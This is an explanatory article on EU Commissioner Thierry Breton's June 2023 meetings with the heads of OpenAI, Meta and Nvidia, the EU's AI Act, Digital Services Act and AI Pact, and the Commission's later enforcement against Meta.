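# Thierry Breton's June 2023 meetings with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang

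## Why did Breton go to California in June 2023?

Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner for the Internal Market, visited technology companies in and around San Francisco on 22 and 23 June 2023 because he wanted them to prepare for two European Union laws. The first was the AI Act, which was then in the last stage of negotiations and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The second was a law on online content that would start applying to the largest platforms two months after his visit. Breton met Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. He also discussed Europe's chip industry with Huang.

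### What Breton could decide

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them, while the elected European Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states amend and adopt them. Breton, a former French economy minister who had also run France Télécom and the IT company Atos, joined the Commission in 2019 with an unusually wide brief. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2024), the minutes of a later hearing in Paris, lists his responsibilities as the internal market, industrial policy, digital affairs, broadcasting, tourism, defence industries and space.

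Breton's power over the companies depended on which law was under discussion. He was a regulator on online content. "I am the enforcer," he told Politico in May when he announced the trip, and Business Recorder's *EU ‘enforcer’ visits Twitter, Meta as new rules loom* (2023) repeated the line on the day he arrived. He was closer to an advocate on artificial intelligence. He had led the work on the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, but Parliament and the member states had to agree on its final wording in negotiations that included the Commission. Breton could at most argue for any changes to the Act that Altman or Zuckerberg requested.

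### The three laws and the pact

The AI Act ties a developer's duties to the risk that a system poses. *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023) notes that the draft had four tiers, and *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023), a statement of 18 June, gives examples that fit them. The law would ban some uses outright, such as social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens on data it has collected without their knowledge, and the systematic use of real-time facial recognition. High-risk systems would be allowed but would face the strictest duties. Breton did not use the term "high-risk", but he said that medical software that reads X-rays would need certification before use, much as a new car model needs approval before it goes on the road. Programs that generate text, images or voices, such as ChatGPT, would have to meet transparency obligations. He called most other applications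 risk-free.

The EU had not yet settled how its AI Act would classify ChatGPT. Breton placed it among the systems with transparency duties, but OpenAI worried that the final text would treat it as high-risk, a concern Altman had voiced in London a month earlier.

The AI Act did not yet have a final text when Breton went to California. The member states had agreed their version in December 2022, with what Breton called "a few amendments" to the Commission's proposal. Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023, eight days before his first meetings in California. Fung's CNN article, *EU official visits Twitter headquarters to ‘stress test’ its ability to handle*, says Parliament had passed the AI Act, but it had only adopted a negotiating position. Parliament, the member states and the Commission still had to settle the final text in negotiations called trilogues. Breton urged Parliament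 and the member states to finish within months. Even then, companies would have a long time to adapt. Breton expected the law to apply in 2026, while press estimates ranged from 2025 to three years after adoption.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) was much further along. It deals with illegal and harmful content online, and its rules for the largest platforms took effect on 25 August 2023. Business Recorder put the number of these platforms at 19, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. They have to open their algorithms and content decisions to officials and researchers, let users appeal when a post is removed, and stop targeting advertising at children. The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its annual turnover for a major violation and, as a last resort, ban the platform from its market if the violation persists.

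The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital companies, which the EU calls gatekeepers. In a speech quoted in Flaherty's *EU opens Silicon Valley office to take on US tech*, Breton complained that some big platforms use their dominance to favour their own products and hold competitors back. Companies large enough to qualify had to report themselves by 3 July 2023, according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI* (2023), and the obligations would follow in 2024. The DMA concerned Meta more than the other two companies whose chiefs Breton met on the Friday.

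Breton devised the AI Pact as a voluntary scheme under which companies would follow parts of the AI Act in the years before it applied. Beyond that the idea was vague, and Breton and his officials described it differently from month to month. In May he told a parliamentary committee that he had in mind the broad outlines of the act, and mentioned labelling AI systems. According to Reuters' *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June*, unnamed EU officials said at the end of that month that members would apply the rules before their enforcement in 2026. In a milder statement on 18 June, Breton said the pact would "inform and raise awareness" of the principles behind the act and the democratic process that produced it, and would match whatever final text the lawmakers adopted.

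A company that signed up to the pact in June 2023 would have been promising early compliance with a law whose wording Parliament and the member states had yet to agree. Supporting the pact in principle therefore committed a company to little, and an executive's praise for it that month is weak evidence of what the company would later accept.

### The May dispute with Altman

Breton announced the pact on 24 May 2023, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had visited Brussels and met several commissioners. In an official summary of their meeting, Breton said that he and Pichai had agreed they could not afford to wait for the law to apply and would work with all AI developers, European and foreign, on a voluntary pact. This is Breton's account; Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment.

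On the same day, Altman was in London, partway through a tour of Europe. He told reporters at University College London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft AI Act, centred on its high-risk category. The draft's wording might have put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that category, which would have meant extra safety requirements for OpenAI. The company had already argued that general-purpose systems like these are not inherently high-risk. Altman said that OpenAI would comply if it could, but that otherwise "we'll cease operating", because there were "technical limits to what's possible".

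*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) gives a fuller account of these remarks, which is less belligerent than its headline. Altman also said that OpenAI would try to comply, that the law was "not inherently flawed" and that the details mattered. He wanted something between the traditional European and American approaches to regulation. But he gave much the same warning to the Financial Times, and he told Reuters that the current draft would over-regulate and that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". Although his warning was conditional, it still put pressure on lawmakers, who were revising the text at the time.

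Breton certainly took it that way. On 25 May, after the Financial Times had published its version, he replied on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", AFP reported. He denied that Europe was holding up the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images, by writing clear rules for it. In the same post, he offered companies help preparing for the act through the AI Pact, according to the newsletter Digital Watch.

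He also told Reuters that the EU's rules protected its citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". Taken literally, this was wrong, or at least premature, because Parliament had not yet voted and three institutions were about to spend months bargaining over the text. He presumably meant that a company could not bargain over it by threatening to leave. OpenAI had also been trying to influence the act by quieter means.

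Altman retreated the next day, 26 May, writing that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. He did not withdraw his objection to the high-risk category.

On 30 May, unnamed EU officials told Reuters that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco in June. The two would discuss how OpenAI would implement the AI Act, and Breton wanted to bring the company into the AI Pact.

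### What Breton said he was going for

This dispute plausibly explains the Altman meeting, but much of the rest of the trip had other origins. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, had agreed in December 2022 to let EU officials run a "stress test" of the platform, a voluntary rehearsal for the DSA, according to Newsday (2023). With the August deadline close, Breton had reason to visit the big platforms regardless of what Altman had said in London.

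Breton put AI first in his statement of 18 June, which grew out of an interview with the newspaper Le Parisien. He wrote that he would be in San Francisco that Thursday and Friday to meet Zuckerberg and Altman "to discuss the AI Pact", and would then go to South Korea and Japan to discuss digital policy with their governments. Most of the statement defends regulating AI. Breton argued that this was no time to "press the pause button" on AI and that clear rules help start-ups because founders can build with more confidence when they know what the law requires. Stricter regulation is usually thought to cost small firms more than large ones, and Breton offered no evidence against that beyond repeating the phrase "legal certainty". He seems to have been addressing Europeans as much as Californians. He wanted Europe to become the "continent of choice" for AI start-ups, and he called on Parliament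 and the member states to adopt the law quickly.

He did not mention Huang, Nvidia's chief. On 22 June, Business Recorder listed the chipmaker's boss among the people Breton planned to see, and Fung named Huang and Pichai. Flaherty added the AI company Anthropic to the list.

The Nvidia meeting also fits awkwardly with the idea that Breton went to explain regulation. The Next Web's *EU plants flag in Silicon Valley ahead of big tech crackdown* (2023) described Breton as pitching the AI Pact to all three executives. Newsday, however, reported that the talks with Huang were about the EU's Chips Act, which is plausible given Breton's industrial brief. EU lawmakers had agreed on the act on 18 April 2023. It included a €43 billion subsidy package and aimed to double Europe's share of world chip output from 10% to 20% by 2030 (Verdict, 2023). Breton needed foreign chip companies to invest, so he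 came to Nvidia with a request, whereas he could make demands of Meta.

In his speech in San Francisco, Breton gave broader reasons for the trip. He said he had come to explain the new European framework, help American firms prepare for it and "debunk a few myths", chiefly that Europe was hostile to innovation or to the United States. Online platforms, he argued, had enjoyed a "free pass" to write their own rules and would now answer to regulators, as banks do. He said American companies were welcome in Europe, "but according to our rules".

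### The itinerary

EU officials carried out most of the stress test at Twitter on Wednesday 21 June, according to Axios' *New EU laws pose a test for Twitter and other U.S. platforms* (2023). Breton went to the company's San Francisco headquarters on Thursday 22 June, where he met its new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, in person and Musk by video.

On that Thursday he also inaugurated the EU's office in San Francisco, according to the list of events in EU Delegation to the United States' *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024). The office had been open since 1 September 2022, when EEAS's *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022) announced it, though several reports treated the inauguration as the opening of a new outpost. Table.Media's *Breton promotes European way of AI in California* (2023) reported that a delegation from the European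 Parliament's legal affairs committee was also in Silicon Valley for talks that week.

On Friday 23 June, Breton met Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, Altman in San Francisco and Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara. The order of the meetings is uncertain. Breton's post about Zuckerberg, reproduced by The Express Tribune (2023), is dated 23 June, and his post about Altman, in The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI* (2023), is dated 24 June. Friday evening in California is already Saturday in Brussels, so the later date might mean that he saw Altman later in the day, or only that he wrote about it later.

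Journalists had expected a briefing on the Friday, but it did not happen. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Breton spoke to reporters after the talks at Meta. He also posted short messages about his meetings with Zuckerberg and Altman.

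## What did each side say about the three meetings?

Altman and Huang spoke publicly about their meetings with Breton. Zuckerberg apparently did not, so most of what the press reported about his views on AI came from Breton. One of Zuckerberg's executives also gave a short statement.

### Altman

Gulf News, which carried Bloomberg's report of the day, reported that Altman agreed with the EU's approach to AI and quoted him directly as saying, "I really appreciate the European institution here". He credited it with "foresight on taking this issue so seriously". He also told Breton that he looked forward to working with him "to be running well in advance" and to "offering a European service in compliance with the European market".

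Altman was speaking to Breton, at least partly on camera. Breton posted a short video of the two of them, and Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023) quotes Altman saying in it that he "would love to show" what OpenAI was doing with watermarks "very soon". Bloomberg did not say whether its quotations came from the same video. Altman had annoyed Breton a month earlier, so some politeness was to be expected in either case.

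The phrase "running well in advance" is the closest Altman came to committing to the AI Pact, whose purpose was early compliance, but it is not a promise to join. No report from the day describes him agreeing to sign up, and Breton did not announce an agreement, though he had good reason to. Reuters had reported in May that recruiting OpenAI was one of his aims for the meeting.

Breton's post about the meeting with Altman, which The Decoder reproduced in full, was cheerful but short on detail. He called it a "good discussion", said the AI Act was "in the finishing line", and added that it would increase citizens' trust and help start-ups. He was looking forward to further talks, "notably on watermarking". The pact appears only as a hashtag. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #117* (2023) lists the pact among the subjects the two men discussed, but describes their friendly tweets afterwards as more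 striking than anything they said in the meeting. That seems fair, since the meeting patched up the May quarrel but left open whether OpenAI would join the pact.

Watermarking was an easy subject for Altman and Breton because OpenAI had work on it to show and Breton could present it as progress on making AI content traceable. Altman's main complaint in May had been that the draft AI Act might class ChatGPT as high-risk. Neither his quoted remarks nor Breton's post mentioned this, though they may have discussed it in private.

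OpenAI also promised watermarks in the United States, so Altman's offer to Breton was not a special concession to the EU. On 21 July, four weeks after the meeting, the White House announced that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Inflection had committed to features such as watermarks on fabricated images. According to Dawn, a White House official said that the commitment covered audio and visual content and that technical work remained. The official did not mention text, which was most of what ChatGPT produced at the time.

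### Zuckerberg

The report that Zuckerberg backed the EU's approach to AI comes from Breton. After their talks in Menlo Park, Breton said that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the EU's regulation of AI, and that they agreed on its risk-based approach and on measures like watermarking. Bloomberg reported in its headline that both Zuckerberg and Altman offered support for EU regulation of AI, and The Decoder wrote more specifically that both had expressed support for the AI Act. This is roughly right for Altman, but neither article quotes Zuckerberg.

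Breton may well have reported the conversation accurately, but agreeing on a risk-based approach commits a company to very little. Meta could accept that the law should sort AI systems by risk and still dispute how it classified Meta's own, as Altman had disputed ChatGPT's classification in May. Breton also had an interest in reporting agreement, because he was pressing Parliament and the member states to finish the law within months.

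He was more restrained in writing. In his post of 23 June, which The Express Tribune reproduced, he described a "productive discussion" on "DSA, DMA & AI Act" and then wrote only about the DSA. He finished with what he called the EU's motto, "Move fast to fix things", a play on Facebook's old slogan, "Move fast and break things". He did not mention alignment on AI or the pact.

Some of Breton's warmest remarks about Zuckerberg were about the DSA, the EU's law on online content, rather than AI. In an article on the content rules, Malay Mail reported that Breton told reporters Zuckerberg "was very involved and knew exactly where we stand". Digital Watch wrote that Zuckerberg had impressed Breton by recognising all the articles of the law and being enthusiastic about it. Breton was also talking about the DSA when he told the radio station France Inter on 26 June that the companies were "not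 dragging their feet".

Speaking for Meta, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said the company had "shared our support for the objectives of the AI Pact", but that "we need to study the details". He added that technology companies should be open about their work on AI and collaborate with the rest of the industry, governments and civil society. In a tweet he called the conversation "constructive". Clegg's statement of support was narrower than Breton's account, since it concerned the voluntary pact, whereas Breton had claimed agreement on the regulation itself. Clegg also said nothing in the quoted statement about risk categories or watermarks. His reservation was reasonable, because Breton had not yet settled what members of the pact would have to do.

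Zuckerberg's public comments on EU regulation come from other years. In a May 2020 video debate with Breton, organised by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, he urged the EU to take the lead in setting global standards for technology. He warned that other countries might otherwise copy China's model, which he called "really dangerous" (Taipei Times, 2020). Those comments fit with Breton's account of a receptive Zuckerberg in 2023. A later remark fits less well. In January 2025 Zuckerberg spoke of working with President Trump against Europe's "ever increasing number of laws institutionalising censorship", which the Centre for European Reform quoted as a sign of growing defiance among American technology firms. But he was criticising the regulation of speech, so the remark is poor evidence of his view of the AI Act.

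The two men also discussed the DMA, the competition law for gatekeepers. Gulf News reported that Zuckerberg was interested in a future test of how Meta's platforms would cope with it, similar to the DSA test he had agreed to for July. The article doesn't quote anyone or name a source for this, though Breton is the most likely one.

Breton also said he had urged Zuckerberg to put more resources into fighting disinformation, especially Russian disinformation in Eastern Europe about the war in Ukraine. Big technology companies had been cutting staff at the time, including content moderators, as AFP noted in a report carried by Malay Mail. Breton told reporters that he would be "particularly vigilant" about progress on disinformation and child protection, and that he expected the "promising commitments" he had heard to produce results. None of the reports from the day includes Zuckerberg's answer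 on Russian disinformation, so it is unclear whether he committed any extra money or people to fighting it.

### Huang

After meeting Breton at Nvidia's headquarters, Huang told reporters that Nvidia was "extremely likely" to invest much more in Europe. According to Verdict, he credited Breton with this "wonderful idea". He explained that Nvidia wanted to be "a global international company" and that he could think of nowhere better to invest, according to Space War's *AI chip giant Nvidia 'extremely likely' to invest in Europe* (2023).

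Huang said Nvidia was "extremely likely" to invest in Europe but gave no amount, date, country or project. Verdict treated this as confirmation that Nvidia planned to start investing in Europe, which is more than Huang said. Deutsch (2023), in *Nvidia CEO Huang says chipmaker 'extremely likely' to invest in Europe*, kept closer to his words and added that Breton had invited Huang to continue the discussion in Brussels the following month.

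The press compared Huang's remark with a series of announcements by Intel, which had just agreed to spend more than €30 billion on a chip plant in Magdeburg, Germany, with about €10 billion in subsidies. The comparison was a little misleading because Intel makes chips in its own factories, whereas Nvidia designs them and pays other companies to manufacture them. Nvidia was therefore never likely to make a similar investment in Europe. It had also invested only modestly abroad, and Verdict noted that most of that money had gone into Israel, where Nvidia had bought the chip designer Mellanox.

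Breton told reporters that AI depended on data, algorithms and computing power, and that the last of these "is thanks to companies like Nvidia". That remark could fit a talk about AI, as Bloomberg reported, or one about the Chips Act. In these reports, neither man mentioned the AI Act or the AI Pact.

### What Nvidia did in Europe afterwards

Huang was still speaking about European investment in the future tense two years later. "We are going to invest billions in here," he said in Paris in June 2025, during a tour of London, Paris and Berlin. The projects that Mukherjee (2025), in *Nvidia's pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders*, described from that tour were mostly partnerships that would put Nvidia's chips into European data centres:

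- Nvidia planned an AI cloud platform in Germany with Deutsche Telekom.
- The French AI company Mistral partnered with Nvidia on a data centre that would use 18,000 of its latest chips in a first phase.
- Huang told the Commission that he would allocate some chip production to the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", four large facilities with a total cost of $20 billion, according to an EU official.

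The $20 billion was the projected cost of the EU's programme, and none of these items is money Nvidia invested in a European company. Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the German government had also struck an AI deal with Nvidia.

On his next big European tour, Huang said in Paris on 13 October 2026 that Nvidia had invested $8 billion of its own capital in Europe over the past year and would announce another $2 billion within a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. He also announced funding for four French start-ups, Doctolib (digital healthcare), Genesis AI (robotics), Pigment (business planning software) and Entalpic (new materials). In London he announced stakes in five more companies.

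By 21 October, Huang had said in Berlin that the total was nearly $10 billion over the past year and that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the last week alone. trend.at's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) reports both statements, but its summary line wrongly implies that the whole $10 billion went into those 14 firms. Based on the numbers Huang gave in Paris, the week's new deals came to about $2 billion. Nvidia's German holdings include the robot makers Agile Robots and Neura Robotics and the AI developer Black Forest Labs.

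Huang's $10 billion figure is for Europe, and his tour and the accompanying announcements included Britain, which is outside the EU. Breton had been asking on behalf of the EU, so the figure probably overstates what he would have counted. Nvidia also donated computing power to the UK, worth $250 million according to the headline of Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026). Because this was a gift in kind, it should be counted separately from the equity stakes.

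Separating Nvidia's investments from its chip sales is harder than these lists suggest, because a start-up that takes Nvidia's money and trains models on its hardware is both an investment and a customer. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am giving you money!* that investors were scrutinising a "circular flow of money" in which Nvidia helps finance the companies that buy its products. That concern is about Nvidia's finances generally, and Basu did not trace any European stake to a chip order.

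None of these reports attributes the spending to Breton. Basu attributed it to Huang's campaign for "sovereign AI", in which each country owns the data centres, data and models it relies on, and to Nvidia's need for new customers as some existing ones looked financially shaky. Mukherjee dated Huang's pitch for sovereign AI to 2023, the year of the Santa Clara meeting, so the timing allows for some influence by Breton. But Nvidia was doing similar work outside the EU, in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India and Malaysia. Huang had also not adopted Breton's view that clear rules attract business. In Germany in October 2026, he pressed Chancellor Friedrich Merz to curb Europe's instinct to regulate, warning that "there's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive".

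### The official record

The Commission holds a written record of the Zuckerberg meeting and has released part of it. On 7 December 2023, Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for all minutes, briefing notes, emails and other papers about the meeting. He filed the request, titled *Documents on meeting Zuckerberg/Breton in June*, under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law, through AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests and the replies. The Commission registered it as case 2023/7285 and set a deadline of 9 January 2024, then extended it to 30 January because it had to consult others.

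Its reply contained a read-out (an official's written summary) of Breton's meeting with Zuckerberg and a file labelled only "Document 2", with parts of the material withheld. The correspondence does not reproduce the text of either document, so it cannot be used to check Breton's claim that he and Zuckerberg were aligned on AI.

Fanta asked for an internal review on 29 January 2024. His letter restates the three grounds on which the Commission had withheld passages, and he contested each of them:

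| Commission's ground | Fanta's objection |
|---|---|
| Disclosure would harm the EU's international relations | EU courts have held that not every internal debate reveals strategy, and that releasing positions already known to negotiating partners does no such harm |
| Disclosure would harm commercial interests | The European Ombudsman has found that not all information about a company is sensitive; the Commission must test each case, and a company's opposition does not bind it |
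| Disclosure would harm decisions still under way | The Commission had not shown that release would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, as the law requires |

The last ground is the most informative about the meeting because, according to Fanta's letter, the Commission said that the hidden passages concerned the continuing law-making on the AI Act and the implementation of the DSA, the DMA and the EU's code of practice on disinformation. This matches the subjects Breton listed publicly. It also means that the papers contain something about the AI Act that the Commission thought too sensitive to release while the law was unfinished. This could be Zuckerberg's view, Breton's view or background prepared by officials.

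Fanta's main argument against secrecy rested on the *De Capitani* judgment, in which the EU's General Court held that openness makes law-making more legitimate because citizens can see the differing views behind it. The court accepted that outside pressure can justify withholding documents, but only if the institution proves that the pressure is real and likely to affect the decision substantially. Fanta also claimed an overriding public interest in disclosure. His case looks strong on the AI Act, because the chief executive of a company that the law would regulate had discussed it privately with the commissioner who led the work on it, and the public had heard only the commissioner's version.

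The Commission missed its first deadline for the review, 19 February 2024, and set a new one of 11 March. The published correspondence ends there, and AsktheEU still lists the request as waiting for an internal review. The argument about unfinished law-making has been much weaker since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

Zuckerberg had also met Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition, on 19 June, four days before he saw Breton. The next day, the Bloomberg journalist Stolton (2023) filed a request, *Zuckerberg Meta Meeting*, for everything from agendas to transcripts. The Commission's competition department replied with two annexes, and AsktheEU marks the request as successful. The covering messages do not show whether Zuckerberg talked to Vestager about AI, so they cannot fill the gap in the record of his meeting with Breton.

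AsktheEU appears to have no request like Fanta's for the Altman or Huang meetings. The closest requests concern later contacts. Henning (2023) sought papers on a meeting between members of Breton's private office and OpenAI on 26 September 2023, which confirms that the two sides kept talking after San Francisco. *Meetings* (Gennet, 2024), a request signed by two Politico journalists, obtained minutes of Nvidia's meeting with Vestager on 12 January 2024. The only record of Breton's conversation with Huang is what the two men told reporters.

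## What was the stress test at Meta, and what came of it?

Breton and Zuckerberg agreed on a stress test in which Commission staff would visit Meta, check how ready it was for the DSA and tell its managers what still needed work. The test was voluntary and had no legal force. The Commission could not fine Meta for doing badly, because the DSA would not bind the company until 25 August 2023.

There appears to be no public report that the test at Meta took place. Twitter and TikTok did go through stress tests, which give a fair idea of what Meta's would have involved.

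### The test at Twitter

Twitter took the stress test first. *Europe just stress-tested Twitter and found it wanting* (Chan, 2023) describes a mock exercise that tested the company's readiness to protect children and to detect and limit risks such as disinformation, in both normal and extreme situations. The EU was offering the same exercise to other technology companies. Breton went through Twitter's results with Musk and Yaccarino on 22 June.

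He announced the outcome that evening. He praised Twitter's "strong commitment" to comply and said that it had identified the key areas it needed to focus on, but that "work needs to continue". He did not name those areas, so outsiders could not tell whether Twitter had done badly on child protection, disinformation or something else. Twitter said that it was "on track to be ready" when the law took effect two months later, which is compatible with his statement that work remained.

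There were reasons to doubt Twitter in particular. It had left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation a month earlier, and Musk had dismissed much of its moderation staff. Breton told Musk and Yaccarino that the company would need adequate resources to comply with the rules, Malay Mail reported. But this was already his public position before the test.

### The complaint about Instagram

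Early in June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram was the main platform paedophile networks used to promote and sell child sexual abuse material. Breton responded on Twitter on 8 June that "Meta's voluntary code on child protection seems not to work" and that Zuckerberg "must now explain and take immediate action". He said he would raise the matter in Menlo Park on 23 June, and that Meta would also have to show how it planned to comply with the DSA or face heavy sanctions after 25 August.

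Breton first presented the Zuckerberg meeting as a confrontation over child safety. Ten days later, in his statement of 18 June, he said its purpose was to discuss the AI Pact.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had strict policies and technology to stop predators from finding or contacting teenagers. According to *EU's Breton Demands Meta Act Against Online Content Targeting Children*, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, she said that Meta had dismantled 27 abusive networks between 2020 and 2022 and had disabled more than 490,000 accounts for breaking its child-safety rules in January 2023 alone. She also said that Meta had set up an internal task force to investigate the new claims. Her figures count only what Meta removed, and the Wall Street Journal's complaint was about the networks it had missed.

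After meeting Zuckerberg, Breton was much milder and spoke of "promising commitments". He did not say publicly what Zuckerberg had told him about Instagram, or whether he was satisfied with the explanation he had demanded on 8 June.

### Did the Meta test take place?

The plan announced on 23 June was to hold the test in July at Meta's EU headquarters in Dublin. TikTok had also signed up for one. In his post about the meeting, which The Express Tribune reproduced, Breton wrote "Preparedness on its way with 1000 Meta employees working on #DSA". He was already judging Meta favourably before anyone had tested it, based on the number of employees assigned. A thousand people is a serious commitment, but it is weak evidence that users could easily report illegal posts.

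TikTok's test went ahead on Monday 17 July, when Commission staff carried it out in the company's Dublin offices. Breton discussed the results with its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, the next day. Fung (2023) reports in *TikTok 'stress test' shows it's not 'fully ready'* that Breton credited TikTok with "dedicating significant resources to compliance" and pointed to changes in its recommendation algorithms and transparency procedures. He then said that "more work is needed to be fully ready" and that officials would check again at the end of the summer.

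TikTok described the same event more mildly. A spokesperson said that the company had "updated" the Commission on its progress in a "constructive meeting", according to Silicon Republic's *TikTok is not compliant with upcoming EU digital rules, test shows* (2023). The article's headline overstates the problem, because in July TikTok was not yet bound by the duties, which began in late August. The article is right, though, that Breton did not make clear exactly what TikTok still had to do.

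There is no comparable announcement for Meta. Fung, writing in the week of the TikTok test, mentioned Meta's only as something officials had planned. Table.Media's *DSA stress test* (2023), published on 19 July, began with "First Twitter, now TikTok". That left less than two weeks of July for the test at Meta. The Commission may have held it quietly, postponed it or dropped it. Since Breton had publicised both of the other results within a day or so, he would probably have publicised a completed test at Meta too.

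In his verdicts on Twitter and TikTok, Breton praised each company's effort, said that more work was needed and gave few specifics. If the missing verdict on Meta had been similar, it would probably have added little to what he had already said in Menlo Park.

The Commission's internal papers might have been more useful, but it has been reluctant to release such papers. In October 2023 Fanta, who later requested the papers on the Zuckerberg meeting, asked for all documents on the Commission's meetings with Twitter since 1 June, a period that includes the stress test. The Commission released some material in December but withheld documents that belonged to its DSA case files, partly because readers could mistake the information for a sign of its final assessment. In *Meetings with Twitter*, Fanta (2023) replied that Breton and others had already commented publicly on Twitter's shortcomings,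 so the papers would hardly prejudice opinion further. He also argued that the Commission should treat DSA enforcement like restaurant hygiene inspections, whose results some German authorities publish to protect customers.

Fanta's comparison fits the stress tests well. Breton wanted the public to know that inspections were happening and announced a verdict after each one, but he did not publish the reasons for it.

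### From rehearsal to investigation

Once the DSA applied, the Commission could demand information from Meta. Late in 2023 it sent Meta a formal request about the protection of minors, including the circulation on Instagram of "self-generated" child sexual abuse material, meaning images that children have made of themselves. It also asked whether Instagram's recommendation system amplified harmful content. Meta had until 22 December to reply, according to EU Reporter's *Commission sends request for information to Meta under the Digital Services Act* (2023). The request was the closest official follow-up to Breton's June complaint.

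On 30 April 2024, ten months after the Menlo Park meeting, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta. These are in-depth investigations that can end in a fine. The Commission suspected problems with deceptive advertising and disinformation, the visibility of political content, the tools for reporting illegal posts, how Meta handled users' complaints, and researchers' access to data. It opened a separate case on child protection in May.

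PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*, which reprints the Commission's announcement, lists the evidence behind the April decision: a risk assessment that Meta submitted in September 2023, Meta's answers to formal requests for information, public reports and the Commission's own analysis. The list does not mention a stress test. The Commission's "own analysis" could include one, but if officials had examined Meta's systems in Dublin the previous summer, they apparently did not think the results worth citing.

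Breton was still commissioner when both cases opened, so his optimism in June 2023 did not make the Commission lenient with Meta. He resigned on 16 September 2024, accusing the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of asking France to withdraw him as its candidate for a second term. In December 2025 the US State Department barred him and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor American views. The Commission condemned the decision. The sanctions were still in place in September 2026, when the French MEP Christophe Grudler asked von der Leyen to get them lifted, according to La Lettre's *L'eurodéputé Christophe Grudler pointe l'immobilisme de von der Leyen face aux sanctions* (2026).

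### What the Commission alleged

The Commission released the results of its investigations under Henna Virkkunen, Breton's successor on digital policy. They are preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law. The company can reply before any final decision, and Meta has disputed several of the findings.

The Commission issued its first set of preliminary findings against Meta on 24 October 2025. It said that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The reporting tools it faulted included those for flagging child sexual abuse material (Arab News, *EU preliminarily finds Meta, TikTok in breach of transparency obligations*, 2025), which connects these findings to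 the complaint of June 2023. Meta said that it disagreed with any suggestion that it had breached the DSA (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

A user who wanted to report an illegal post had to click between 11 and 20 times and give a legal explanation, and saw prompts suggesting they consult a lawyer first. A user whose post Meta had removed could appeal, but could not give reasons or attach evidence.

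If the tools worked the same way in 2023, officials could have found problems like these in a single day at Meta's offices by counting clicks. The Commission published this criticism 26 months after the law began to apply to Meta. A stress test with published results might have revealed the problems much earlier, though Meta would have had no legal duty to fix them before 25 August 2023.

In the same announcement, the Commission accused both Meta and TikTok of giving researchers inadequate access to public data, such as the number of likes, comments and reposts on a piece of content. TikTok had gone through its stress test and Meta apparently had not, so this one comparison does not suggest that the test helped TikTok much on this point.

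The child-protection case took longer. On 29 April 2026, nearly three years after Breton demanded "immediate action", the Commission said that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, although Meta's own terms set 13 as the minimum age. The platforms relied mainly on users stating their own age, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*. The finding concerned children's access to the platforms, not the networks selling abuse material that had prompted Breton's demand.

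On 10 July 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings on addictive design. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta had not properly assessed the harm these features could do to the physical and mental health of users, particularly minors and vulnerable adults.

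### A settlement and a new charge

Meta settled part of the October 2025 case on 30 November 2026. The Commission accepted a set of commitments from the company and made them legally binding, with four months to carry them out. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks.
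- They will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and will no longer have to give a legal explanation.
- Meta will remove the prompts about consulting a lawyer.
- People who appeal against a moderation decision will get a text box and will be able to attach up to three files.

This spared Meta a fine on these points, and it also means the Commission never made a final ruling on whether the old tools broke the law. But Meta's agreement to cut as many as 20 clicks to two is good evidence that the old process was longer than necessary. If Meta uses the full four months, its European users will get the simpler tools at the end of March 2027, more than three and a half years after the DSA began to apply to the company.

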